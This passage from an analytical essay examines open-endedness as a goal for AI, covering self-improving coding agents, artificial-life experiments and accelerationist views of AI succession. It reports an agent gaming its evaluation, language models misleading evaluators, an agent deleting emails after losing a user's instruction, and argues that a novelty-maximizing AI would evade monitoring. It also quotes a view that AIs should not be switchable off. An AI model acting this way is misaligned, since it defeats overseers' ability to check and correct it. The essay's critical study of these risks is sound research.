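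- **Novelty:** for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ with ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*). If the observer stops studying, harder artifacts are always still to come.
- **Learnability:** whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*). Studying more of the earlier artifacts makes a later one easier to predict.

Physics papers are an informal example. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers helps the student predict the later ones.

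Random static on a television fails the novelty condition. Nobody can predict the next picture, but once the observer has learned the odds, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching to unrelated channels, the pictures can remain novel but fail the learnability condition, because seeing past channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading a fixed copy of Wikipedia in order of difficulty. It would pass the tests of novelty and learnability for a while. A reader with a perfect memory would eventually know it all, and novelty would end. A human reader would start to forget things, such as what a derivative is, and then struggle with topics that depend on them, such as the chain rule. Having read more would no longer help, so learnability would fail. Hughes and colleagues therefore allow for systems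 that are open-ended only up to some time limit. AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, stopped producing much novelty after about a month of training.

### A different observer makes a different goal

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was open-ended for expert players during its training because they could learn from its strategies and it went on to find new ones that beat them. None of its strategies would be new to someone who already knew perfect play, and an average player would eventually be unable to learn more from them. An instruction to maximize open-endedness therefore has to specify an observer. If the observers are humans, the AI has to produce things that people can follow. The definition also allows a system to be its own observer, in which case it needs no people.

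Even with a human observer, the definition protects very little, because it requires only someone who can study the artifacts. A well-read prisoner would meet that requirement as well as a thriving civilization would.

The formal conditions also have a trivial solution. Suppose a machine flips a coin every second and publishes the complete record so far. Someone who has seen the first *t* records knows the first *t* flips, so they lack *T* − *t* bits of any later record *T*. After 10 records, the observer lacks 90 bits of the 100th and 990 bits of the 1,000th, so there are always harder records to come. After 50 records, the observer lacks only 50 bits of the 100th, so studying helps. The machine is therefore open-ended forever for anyone who can remember all the flips and counts each wrong guess as an error. The encrypted zeros that would satisfy a curious agent do not meet the conditions,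 because each new key makes past messages useless for predicting the next one.

Hughes and colleagues could answer that the observer decides which features are worth predicting. An observer who doesn't care about coin flips would not count errors in predicting them, so for that observer the machine would produce nothing new. This is a fair reply, but it means the observer's taste, rather than the formula, excludes worthless novelty.

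### Language models as judges of interestingness

In novelty search, a researcher supplies this taste by choosing how to describe behaviour. A researcher who records only where a robot stops, for example, treats its route as unimportant. Such a description is much harder to write for an agent that could learn thousands of different skills. *OMNI* (2023) instead uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, on the grounds that a model trained on huge amounts of human writing has absorbed people's sense of what is interesting. An agent can then practise tasks that are both learnable and interesting, and ignore endless small variations.

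*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) also uses a language model to invent the tasks and write the code for their simulated environments. The system compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive and uses a model to judge whether it is interestingly different, for instance because it is surprising or worthwhile. The method resembles scientific publishing, in which researchers build on a few earlier works and then check the literature to see whether their idea is new.

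This deliberately brings human values back into the goal, because a task scores well only if it resembles what people find interesting. But people's interest is a poor guide to their welfare, since millions of readers are interested in wars, shipwrecks and murders that they would hate to experience.

A learned judge is also a measure that an optimizer can exploit. If the judge only has to choose among a few hundred proposed tasks, its occasional mistakes do little harm. An agent that searched hard for whatever the judge rates highest would look for those mistakes, and might find a description that leads the judge to rate a list of coin flips as highly interesting. In the position paper *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) warn that models of interestingness may be misaligned with human values. An open-ended system could then produce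 work that is new but uninformative, misleading or repetitive.

Asking people directly would not fully solve the problem. Sheth and colleagues cite evidence that language models can learn to mislead human evaluators, and they worry that people's preferences will adapt to what the machines produce. An agent scored on human interest could raise its score by changing what people find interesting.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

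Some of the most successful open-ended systems are programs that improve their own code. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof that each change is an improvement, which is almost never possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing in their *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It works on coding agents, each consisting of a fixed language model and evolving software that guides how the model uses tools and organizes its work.

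The system starts with one agent in an archive. In each round it picks a parent, favouring agents that score well on coding tests and have few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

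After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents had learned, for instance, to edit individual lines instead of replacing whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. The improvements also helped when the researchers switched to a newer model, with which the original software solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved software solved 59.5%.

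When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and kept only the latest working agent, one bad change made later progress harder. In the full system, two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, likewise says in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that branching from any agent in the archive helps avoid getting stuck with an inferior design.

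The archive encourages variety, but test scores largely determine which agents reproduce. The experiment is good evidence that keeping varied candidates helps to reach a measurable target, but it does not show what would happen without such a target. Targets can also be gamed. The developers reported that one agent raised its score by exploiting the evaluation instead of fixing the fault it was assigned.

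Later systems changed how the search chooses parents and edits code. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wang and colleagues, scores a possible parent by how well all its descendants perform, because a mediocre agent may have excellent offspring. The *Mendel Gödel Machine*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), adds two kinds of edit, one based on comparing an agent's work across several tasks to find a recurring weakness, and the other on comparing its work with that of an agent from a different branch that tried the same task. The table includes SWE-bench results for both systems, taken from *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026).

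| System | Test | Starting score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Huxley | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | – | 56.7% |
| Mendel | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | – | 78.3% |
| Mendel | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.3% |

The systems used different language models and sets of tasks, so the scores in the table can't be used to rank the search methods. On Polyglot, the Mendel machine started well above the Darwin machine's final score, but it still made a large gain, entirely from changes to the software around the model. With a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the evolved software reached 96.9%.

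All three machines rely on the fact that modifying an agent is a coding task, so an agent that codes better can also improve itself better. Learning to write better poetry would not help an agent improve itself in this way. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this limitation by letting agents also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. The system did about as well as the Darwin machine on Polyglot, and it also improved at reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for robots. Some agents gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track their performance, which helped when the researchers moved the agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. People still chose the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for selecting parents. The researchers say that their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

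### Creativity against control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that open-ended search is hard to control because its designers influence the results only indirectly. The designers set the conditions for a whole system of innovation, much as a regulator does for an economy. The search may therefore reward something other than what the designers wanted, and the agents it produces may develop goals that differ from both.

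Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is biological evolution, which rewards survival and reproduction. People instead want things that tended to help their ancestors reproduce, such as food and sex, and they use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues think this gap is fortunate because it let people use reason to question their desires and pursue justice, love and understanding. Much of this would disappear if society were organized only to maximize reproduction. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth exists because humans outgrew the incentive that produced them. Much work on AI alignment tries to prevent this kind of gap between a system's incentives and its aims.

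The argument gives a reason to hope that agents from an open-ended search will outgrow the search's incentives. But it counts against making novelty an AI's terminal goal, because the AI would have a reason to protect that goal from change. One favourable case also does not show that agents usually change for the better, and Ecoffet and colleagues themselves ask how likely evolution was to produce beings with moral values like ours.

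Ecoffet and colleagues give mixed evidence about whether people can control open-ended processes. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape what an open-ended process has made. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and left the pest unaffected. The researchers offer few confident recommendations. They suggest restarting an artificial search many times from the same point to see how much its results depend on chance. They also propose a challenge in which novelty search must find as many behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall.

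### Seven risks of open-ended AI

Sheth and colleagues focus on language-model agents that keep adapting after people start using them. They list seven kinds of risk:

| Risk | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Unpredictability | Nobody can foresee later artifacts well enough to rule out harmful ones |
| Creativity against control | Guidance becomes outdated as the agent and its surroundings change |
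| Misalignment | An agent that passes a safety test may later develop different aims |
| Poor traceability | Investigators can't reproduce a result or find its cause |
| Wasted resources | Long, expensive runs may produce little of value |
| Social and human risks | Discoveries come faster than institutions can adapt, and responsibility is unclear |
| Trade-offs | Gains in speed and novelty come at the expense of safety |

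They derive the first risk from the definition of open-endedness. If artifacts must keep getting harder to predict, safety checks on today's artifacts may be little evidence that later ones are safe. This is a good reason to keep testing, but unpredictability alone does not make a system dangerous. The coin-flipping machine is open-ended and harmless. An AI composer could surprise its listeners forever and still predictably write only music. The danger depends on what the artifacts can do, so Sheth and colleagues recommend tighter limits for science and robotics than for art and games.

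They make the stronger claim that improving any two of safety, speed and novelty necessarily makes the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw, a software agent that reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its registry of add-on skills. The example is consistent with the claim but hardly proves it, since ordinary software that grows quickly often has security holes too.

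Another OpenClaw incident shows more clearly how a user can lose control of an agent during a long task. The user had told the agent to ask before acting on their email. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software compressed it and lost the instruction. The agent started deleting emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. The cause was a memory failure rather than a search for novelty, but open-ended agents are meant to run for much longer, so such failures have more time to occur.

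Sheth and colleagues propose continuous monitoring, limits on how much each artifact may differ from earlier ones, and exploration that stays close to behaviour already known to be safe. These measures would reduce novelty, so an AI with novelty as its final goal would have a reason to get around them.

Hughes and colleagues add that people can guide an open-ended system only if they understand what it produces. A system that became too complex for people to learn from would also stop being open-ended for them. But an AI with a better memory might still consider itself open-ended long after people could no longer follow what it produced, so Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers on questions of safety.

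### The case for open-endedness as a method

Researchers value open-ended search because the steps towards an ambitious goal often look nothing like the goal. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that the potential of deep neural networks was unclear for many years, and that the field benefited from exploring many approaches at once. Hughes and colleagues think a superhuman AI will also need open-ended search, because nobody can collect in advance all the data that future discoveries require. The AI will have to form hypotheses, test them and build on the results.

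These researchers value novelty and open-endedness as ways to make discoveries, and none of them proposes either as the final goal of a powerful AI. Lehman and Stanley say that novelty search doesn't solve every problem, and they recommend it where the obvious measure of progress is misleading. Ecoffet and colleagues treat the rewards in an open-ended search as a guess about what will lead to the designer's real aim, which includes avoiding harm. Zhang and colleagues hope for AI that keeps improving in line with human values. Hughes and colleagues want people to steer open-ended systems towards knowledge that humanity can understand and benefit from, and warn that without this direction a system might end up producing obscure theorems and useless proteins.

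## What artificial life and biology show about evolution without a goal

The open-ended programs described so far worked towards tests that people had chosen, or relied on a judge to decide what was interesting. Researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, machines or chemistry, often set no target. They build a small world in which things copy themselves with occasional errors, and watch what evolves. Their results are the best experimental evidence about what an AI would get if it let evolution run without steering it.

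### Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes one of the first of these worlds, Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote a single program of 80 instructions that finds its own beginning and end, reserves a free block of memory, copies itself there and starts the copy running. Programs can read and run one another's code but can't overwrite it. Once the memory is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, mostly old ones and those that make many errors. Random bit flips mutate the programs.

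Parasites typically appeared within the first few million executed instructions, and other ways of life followed. Ray traced one type of parasite to a single flipped bit. Programs mark their parts with short patterns. In Ray's ancestor, 1100 marks the start of the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the program. A mutation that turns 1100 into 1110 labels the start of the copying routine as the end of the program, so the program's offspring have only 45 instructions. These offspring have no copying routine, but they can run a neighbour's.

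| Type | Instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copies itself |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| Immune host | 79 | Copies itself and resists the 45-instruction parasite |
| New parasite | 51 | Gets around that immunity |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Captures the processor of any parasite that runs its code, and uses it to copy itself |
| Social program | 61 | Copies itself only beside similar programs |
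| Cheater | 27 | Sits between social programs and captures the processor as it passes |

Ray designed only the ancestor. The parasites also helped maintain variety. When he started a world with 20 sizes of host and switched off mutation, only 8 sizes survived. With a parasite added, 16 survived, including the parasite.

The programs shrank because each got the same amount of processor time, which let shorter ones copy themselves faster. When Ray gave out time in proportion to length, shorter programs lost this advantage. In those runs, which lasted up to 2.86 billion executed instructions, most programs stayed about 80 instructions long for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within another million or two, programs 400 to 800 instructions long took over. Ray saw no later move to a very different range of sizes, except in two communities that died out soon after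 their programs grew longer, probably because long programs collected too many copying errors.

Later measurements count against Ray's description of Tierra's evolution as open-ended. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured the complexity of programs in a Tierra run that favoured neither long nor short ones, and found that they grew longer without becoming more complex. *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra* describes a later experiment that also found no open-ended growth in complexity. It suggests measuring the complexity of the whole ecosystem instead of single programs, which is reasonable because most of the innovations that evolved in Tierra were ways of exploiting other programs.

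### Avida and the value of small rewards

Avida, a later world of self-copying programs, adds a reward for useful work. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to test whether evolution can build something complicated in small steps. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but do nothing else. Programs ran faster if they performed any of nine logic functions. The easiest functions made a program run twice as fast, and the hardest, EQU, made it run 32 times as fast. EQU compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. Each run lasted nearly 16,000 generations, measured by the ancestor's speed of reproduction.

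| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and six or seven others | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

No particular simpler function was necessary for evolving EQU, but populations needed some of them. Populations rewarded only for EQU did not evolve it, even though they tried about 21 million variants on average, compared with 12 million in populations also rewarded for simpler functions. Without those additional rewards, selection did not preserve the simpler functions from which EQU could be built.

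Some of the mutations that led to EQU were harmful. In one population that Lenski and colleagues studied in detail, a mutation cut a program's rate of reproduction by more than half. The next mutation in the same line produced EQU, and when the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. Three of the 23 successful populations depended on a harmful mutation of this kind.

The experiment is strong evidence that selection can build complex functions, but the researchers decided which functions to reward. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* criticizes work with Avida on this point, because Avida's programs don't interact directly and need an imposed task to keep evolution from stagnating.

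### When selection meets the measure and misses the intent

Imposing tasks on evolving programs brings back Goodhart's law. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects researchers' anecdotes about programs that evolved in unexpected ways. In one, Charles Ofria, who also worked on the EQU experiment, wanted to study an Avida population in which no mutation made programs reproduce faster. After each mutation, the system tested the mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The population still reproduced faster over time, because programs had evolved not to copy themselves when given the test's inputs, and so passed the test. Ofria then made the test inputs resemble those in the main world. Programs evolved that performed the rewarded functions only some of the time, so some of them still passed.

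In another case, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to evolve ways of moving, and selected them for speed. Some became tall and rigid and fell over, which made them move fast during the test.

Neither the programs nor the creatures needed to know what the researchers wanted. Ofria's test deleted the fast programs it detected, so only undetected fast programs remained.

### Counting innovations that last

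How could anyone tell whether evolution has really stopped producing anything new? Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, proposed a statistical test. A researcher chooses components to follow, such as genes, whole genomes or families of species. Each component has a counter that goes up by one in every time step in which the component exists. The idea is that useful innovations tend to last. Three statistics summarize the counters:

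- **Diversity** is the number of components that exist now.
- **Mean activity** is the sum of their counters divided by diversity.
- **New activity** adds up only the counters in a narrow band, just above the age at which a component has probably proved useful, and divides the sum by diversity.

Suppose three genes have counters of 10, 40 and 100, and the band runs from 30 to 50. Diversity is 3, mean activity is 150 / 3 = 50, and new activity is 40 / 3, or about 13.

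A useless gene can also last a long time by luck, so Bedau and colleagues run a "neutral shadow" beside each artificial world. The shadow has the same mutation rate and timing of births and deaths, but chance decides which members reproduce and die. Only activity beyond the shadow's level counts as adaptive. The researchers then sort long-run behaviour into three classes.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
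|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | All neutral shadows |
| 2. Bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo, with suitable settings |
| 3. Unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | Families in the fossil record |

Echo, John Holland's simulated world in which agents fight, trade and mate, never got beyond class 2. The fossil record reached class 3 because the number of families kept growing over roughly the last 540 million years. This result is less secure than it looks because the history of life has no neutral shadow, and because geologists have more recent fossils to study than old ones, which exaggerates the growth.

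Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* reports the first artificial system to pass the test. In Geb, up to 400 agents live on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Each has an evolved neural network that controls when it moves, turns, kills the agent in front of it or reproduces with it. Nobody scores the agents, so their success depends on what the others do. Channon counted the genetic rules that build the networks. In a typical run of six million time steps, new activity stayed positive and mean activity kept rising, but diversity stayed bounded because the small world could support only one or two species at a time. Geb therefore reached class 3 in a different way from the fossil record. Of the 20 runs, two went wrong because the population almost died out, and one because a harmful mutation took over.

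Channon then argued that the test should use the median instead of the mean, because when diversity is bounded, a single gene that never disappears makes the mean rise forever. Channon also objected that the shadow drifts away from the world it is meant to match. A revised version of the test reset the shadow to match the real population every thousand steps, and credited a gene only if it survived in the real population but died out in the shadow. Geb passed this version too.

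The revised test is better, but an AI that maximized these statistics could still pass it with a dull world, because the statistics don't require genes to do anything interesting. Suppose the AI maintains a population with 100 genes. It protects 60 of them permanently and replaces each of the other 40 once that gene has lasted long enough to count as useful. New activity stays positive, and the mean and median grow without limit. Chance would eventually eliminate some of the protected genes in the shadow, so their survival counts as adaptation.

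A more basic difficulty is that someone has to choose what to count. *TerraLingua* (2026), which describes an ecology of language-model agents with no preset objectives, points out that most definitions fix in advance what to measure, while open-ended systems produce kinds of novelty nobody anticipated. Bedau and colleagues acknowledge the same problem, but expect a major innovation to affect the statistics at several levels. For example, a count of cell types would have jumped when multicellular life appeared.

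### Proposed conditions and broader measures

Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley, one of the inventors of novelty search, asked what a world needs for its evolution to continue. In 2014 they proposed four necessary conditions:

1. Individuals must meet some minimal, nontrivial requirement before they can reproduce.
2. New individuals must create new ways to meet that requirement.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
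4. Nothing must limit, in principle, how large and complex individuals can become.

Soros and Stanley built a simulated world called Chromaria to test whether open-ended evolution needs four conditions. Its coloured creatures can reproduce only if they find a place to settle where their colours suit the surroundings. A creature that settles becomes part of the scenery, so it creates places for others with new colours. Soros and Stanley compared this world with versions that each lacked one condition, and found that evolution was less productive without it. This is good evidence that the conditions matter in Chromaria. Showing that every open-ended system needs them would require similar tests in very different worlds, and a system that met all four might still not be open-ended.

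The first condition requires creatures only to meet a low standard. Once a creature has found a place that suits it well enough, a closer match brings no further advantage, so many ways of life can exist side by side. Replacing the standard with a score to maximize would remove this protection for variety.

In 2019, Emily Dolson and colleagues released MODES, a set of measures that anyone can apply to different evolving systems. The measures first filter out lineages that leave no lasting descendants, which removes much of the noise from recent mutations. They then track four properties of the remaining lineages: how much they change, how much of the change is new, how complex they become, and how ecologically diverse they are. Measuring these separately is useful because a system can score high on one and low on another. Anyone who wanted to combine them into a single goal for an AI would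 still have to decide how much complexity is worth a given loss of diversity.

### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida begin with a program that a person wrote. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues asked in *Computational Life* (2024) whether self-copying programs can arise from random code. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each, in a simple language they called BFF. The system repeatedly joins two programs, runs the result and separates them. Programs can alter themselves and each other while they run, and the system doesn't score them.

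Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. Starting conditions alone could not explain this, because a takeover happened in only 3 of 1,000 runs that stopped after 128 rounds. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

A follow-up by members of the same Google team has revised that account. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a detector that identifies a replicator before it spreads, and compared the soup with plain random sampling.

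| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it is the length of a program, so copying can start at the right distance. With a good mix of bytes, random sampling therefore found replicators much faster than interaction did. Interaction was necessary only for a replicator to take over. When Knierim and colleagues limited how far programs could combine pieces they had copied earlier, replicators still appeared but no longer spread through the soup.

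Replicators may also never appear. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw none after billions of executions, although hand-written replicators often took over. The shortest one they could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language, which may be too long to arise by chance.

The original study detected takeovers by measuring "high-order entropy", roughly the information in the individual bytes minus the soup's compressed size per byte. This measure is near zero for noise and rises when copies fill the soup. It detects takeovers well but would be a poor goal, because one long random string repeated endlessly would score close to the maximum.

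### New worlds, and whether any of them is open-ended

In *Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026), the same rules produce endless novelty in a small world and a monopoly in a larger one. Patterns of coloured cells compete in pairs on a grid. A hash function gives each pattern an arbitrary but fixed score, and the pattern with the higher score copies itself over the other, with some errors. Larger patterns have far more possible forms, so there is always a chance of finding a better one.

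On grids up to 300 cells wide, the average pattern size stayed at two or three cells, but new patterns kept appearing for 20,000 steps with no clear sign of slowing. On wider grids, in most conditions at least half the runs ended with a single structure covering about 65% of the grid. It won because the program picks cells at random to decide which patterns compete, so a large pattern gets more chances to copy itself. On these wider grids, average scores tended to fall as average sizes rose, even though the rules favoured high scores in each contest.

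Other researchers use AI to search for interesting simulated worlds. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024), Kumar, Lu and colleagues use a model trained on pictures and text to evaluate videos of simulations. Their system, ASAL, adjusts a simulation's settings until the pictures match a description, keep looking new over time, or differ as much as possible from those of other simulations. It found previously unseen lifeforms in Lenia, a world of smoothly moving patterns, and in Boids, a simulation of flocking. It also found simple grid worlds that Kumar and colleagues consider as open-ended as Conway's Game of Life. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to search for Lenia worlds that keep changing in new ways.

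These searches save researchers much trial and error. They are weaker evidence of lasting open-endedness, because each video is finite and the model processes only what is visible in it. A pattern could look new in every frame without building on what came before.

The most recent claim to pass the activity test is more cautious than Channon's. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) followed genes in a simulation of how species form and found that total activity, the sum of all the counters, can grow without bound.

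By December 2026, artificial systems had passed some tests of open-ended evolution, but none had matched the way Earth's biosphere kept producing new and more complex forms of life. Whether a system's evolution counts as open-ended depends partly on the definition, and *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that researchers have not fully agreed on one. These systems are also tiny compared with an ocean full of bacteria, so their failures don't prove that evolution in a larger system would stop producing new forms.

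### Does biological evolution favour complexity?

Even for the biosphere, biologists dispute whether evolution pushes complexity upward. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that complexity could rise without such a push. Life began near the minimum complexity possible for a living thing, so lineages could move a long way only towards greater complexity. Random change would therefore raise average complexity, just as a drunkard staggering at random beside a wall drifts away from it on average.

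Suppose a lineage starts at the minimum possible complexity and, in each of 100 periods, is equally likely to become one step more or less complex. If a step down would take it below the minimum, it stays where it is. After 100 periods, the average lineage is seven or eight steps above the minimum, and the most complex of a thousand such lineages is usually at least 30 steps above it. But the most common level is still the minimum, which is roughly where bacteria remain.

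If selection pushed most lineages upward, lineages far from the minimum should become more complex more often than they become simpler. The fossil evidence for this is weak. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* reports that, by several measures, the complexity of organisms has barely grown since a large jump at the start of the Cambrian period. *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra* makes the same point about organisms, but argues that ecosystems have clearly become more complex.

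Richard Dawkins replied to Gould that a random walk is a poor description of how eyes or echolocation evolve. In an arms race between predators and prey, improvements accumulate on each side, so a lineage can keep improving in a particular respect for a long time. This is compatible with Gould's account of life as a whole, because some lineages can gain complex adaptations while others, such as many parasites, lose them.

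Daniel McShea and Robert Brandon go further than Gould. Their zero-force evolutionary law (2010) states that wherever there is variation and heredity, diversity and complexity tend to increase unless selection or some constraint prevents it. They use "complexity" to mean only how much an organism's parts differ from one another. They compare its increase to the aging of a new picket fence, whose identical boards gradually collect different stains and dents.

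Suppose two parts start out the same length, and each randomly gains or loses one unit per generation, with no selection for a difference in length. After *n* generations, the average squared difference between them is 2*n*, so after 100 generations they typically differ by about √200, or 14 units.

Critics, including the philosopher Elliott Sober and colleagues, have questioned how general the law is. The calculation depends on the parts having room to differ. If two parts can each only be black or white and they start out different, random changes will make them the same about half the time, and complexity will fall on average. Complexity in this sense also doesn't depend on whether the parts work, so an AI that promoted it would have as much reason to damage organs in different ways as to improve them.

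Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and colleagues proposed a law in 2023 that does refer to function. It uses functional information:

*I* = −log₂ *F*

Here *F* is the fraction of all possible arrangements that perform a function at least as well as the arrangement being measured. If one arrangement in 1,000 does so, its functional information is about 10 bits. According to the law, functional information increases when many different arrangements of a system undergo selection for a function. Wong and colleagues apply this to minerals and stars as well as living things, because they count persistence itself as a function.

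The formula is clear once we specify the function and the possible arrangements, but critics object that nobody can count the possible arrangements of a cell, and that one molecule may have different functions in different settings. The BFF experiments show how much the score depends on such choices. If all bytes are equally likely, about one random program in 29 million copies itself, which gives self-copying a score of roughly 25 bits. If half the bytes are instructions, the score drops to about 19 bits for the same function in the same language.

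Critics also doubt that the proposal is a new law, because selection for a function unsurprisingly favours arrangements that perform it well. The proposal offers a common measure for very different systems, but the measure doesn't distinguish good functions from bad ones. For example, a virus gains functional information when it becomes better at infecting people.

### A population is not an agent with a goal

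Natural selection has no goal. A variant spreads because it leaves more copies under present conditions, and those conditions change as its rivals evolve. An agent with a terminal goal compares possible futures and can accept a loss now for a larger gain later. In Avida, for example, none of the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU evolved it, but Lenski and colleagues, designing for that function, wrote a 19-instruction program that performs it.

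Stagnation in Tierra is therefore weak evidence that an AI would fail to keep evolution going, because the AI could enlarge the world, change its rules or design new organisms itself. The richness of a rainforest is also weak evidence of what the AI would build. Evolution produced rainforests without aiming at any measure of evolution, but an agent optimizing hard for such a measure would look for the process that scores well with the fewest resources, and a population of protected and rotating genes might be enough.

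The anecdotes apply much better to AI. Ofria's programs exploited a gap between his test and his purpose without foresight or any understanding of the test. An agent with both could find such gaps sooner. The parasites and monopolies matter too, because an AI might decide not to steer evolution. It would then get whatever copies itself best, which could be a rich ecosystem or one structure that fills most of the available space. If it did steer evolution, it would need a standard for choosing between those outcomes, and the goal of keeping evolution going doesn't supply one.

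## Continued evolution as a goal

Some thinkers believe that evolution supplies a standard because it has a direction we ought to follow. Effective accelerationists, Richard Sutton, Daniel Faggella and Ben Goertzel all expect machines to surpass humanity and think this could be good. They disagree about whether we ought to follow evolution, whether it will simply happen, or whether it matters because it produces something better.

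### Four views of what comes after humanity

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology and markets to develop as fast as possible. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) starts from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter driven by outside energy can settle into structures that absorb and release that energy well. It concludes that the universe strongly favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. Jezos and bayeslord argue that life does this, that intelligence does it faster, and that capitalism does it on the scale of a civilization.

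The movement aims to follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up. Beff Jezos and bayeslord have no special loyalty to biological life, and think that intelligence will have to move into other materials to reach the stars. They predict where evolution will lead and also treat its direction as a guide to what people should do. They want it to produce a larger and smarter civilization.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton helped to create reinforcement learning and received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025. At a conference in Toronto in 2023, according to Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and suggested treating some AIs more like citizens than tools. He made exceptions for systems such as self-driving cars. In 2025 he gave Patel four reasons for thinking that AI or technologically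 augmented humans will inevitably succeed us:

1. No government or organization can set a single course for humanity.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

This is a prediction, and Sutton accepts that succession could go well or badly, but he encourages people to be proud of AI succeeding them. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he describes AI as the universe's inevitable next big step and recommends decentralized cooperation over central control based on fear. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him comparing AIs to children, whom no parent would want to be able to switch off. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA. But he told Patel that people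 should seek voluntary change and not have change imposed on them.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants humanity to build a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. In his podcast episode *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, he looks for posthuman minds that "deserve to steer the future". He particularly cares whether the successor is conscious and whether it keeps expanding what he calls potentia, all the powers by which living things persist and act. He likens life to a flame and humanity to one torch that carries it. Evolution produced humanity, but Faggella sees it as a means to more potentia, and he would not consider an unconscious machine worthy just because it outcompeted us.

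The AI researcher Ben Goertzel is the least devoted to evolution of the four. In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), he expects humans to merge with technology and spread through the cosmos, and names joy, growth and choice as his basic values. Growth means that new patterns form while old ones continue in some way. In a 2004 essay, he had combined these values into a principle for powerful AI, "voluntary joyous growth". An AI that replaced unwilling people with joyless machines would violate this principle no matter how fast the machines evolved.

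| Position | What evolution is | What is valuable in the end |
|---|---|---|
| e/acc | A prediction and an authority | Growth of intelligence and civilization |
| Sutton | A prediction, which people should welcome | Left open, though he wants change to be voluntary |
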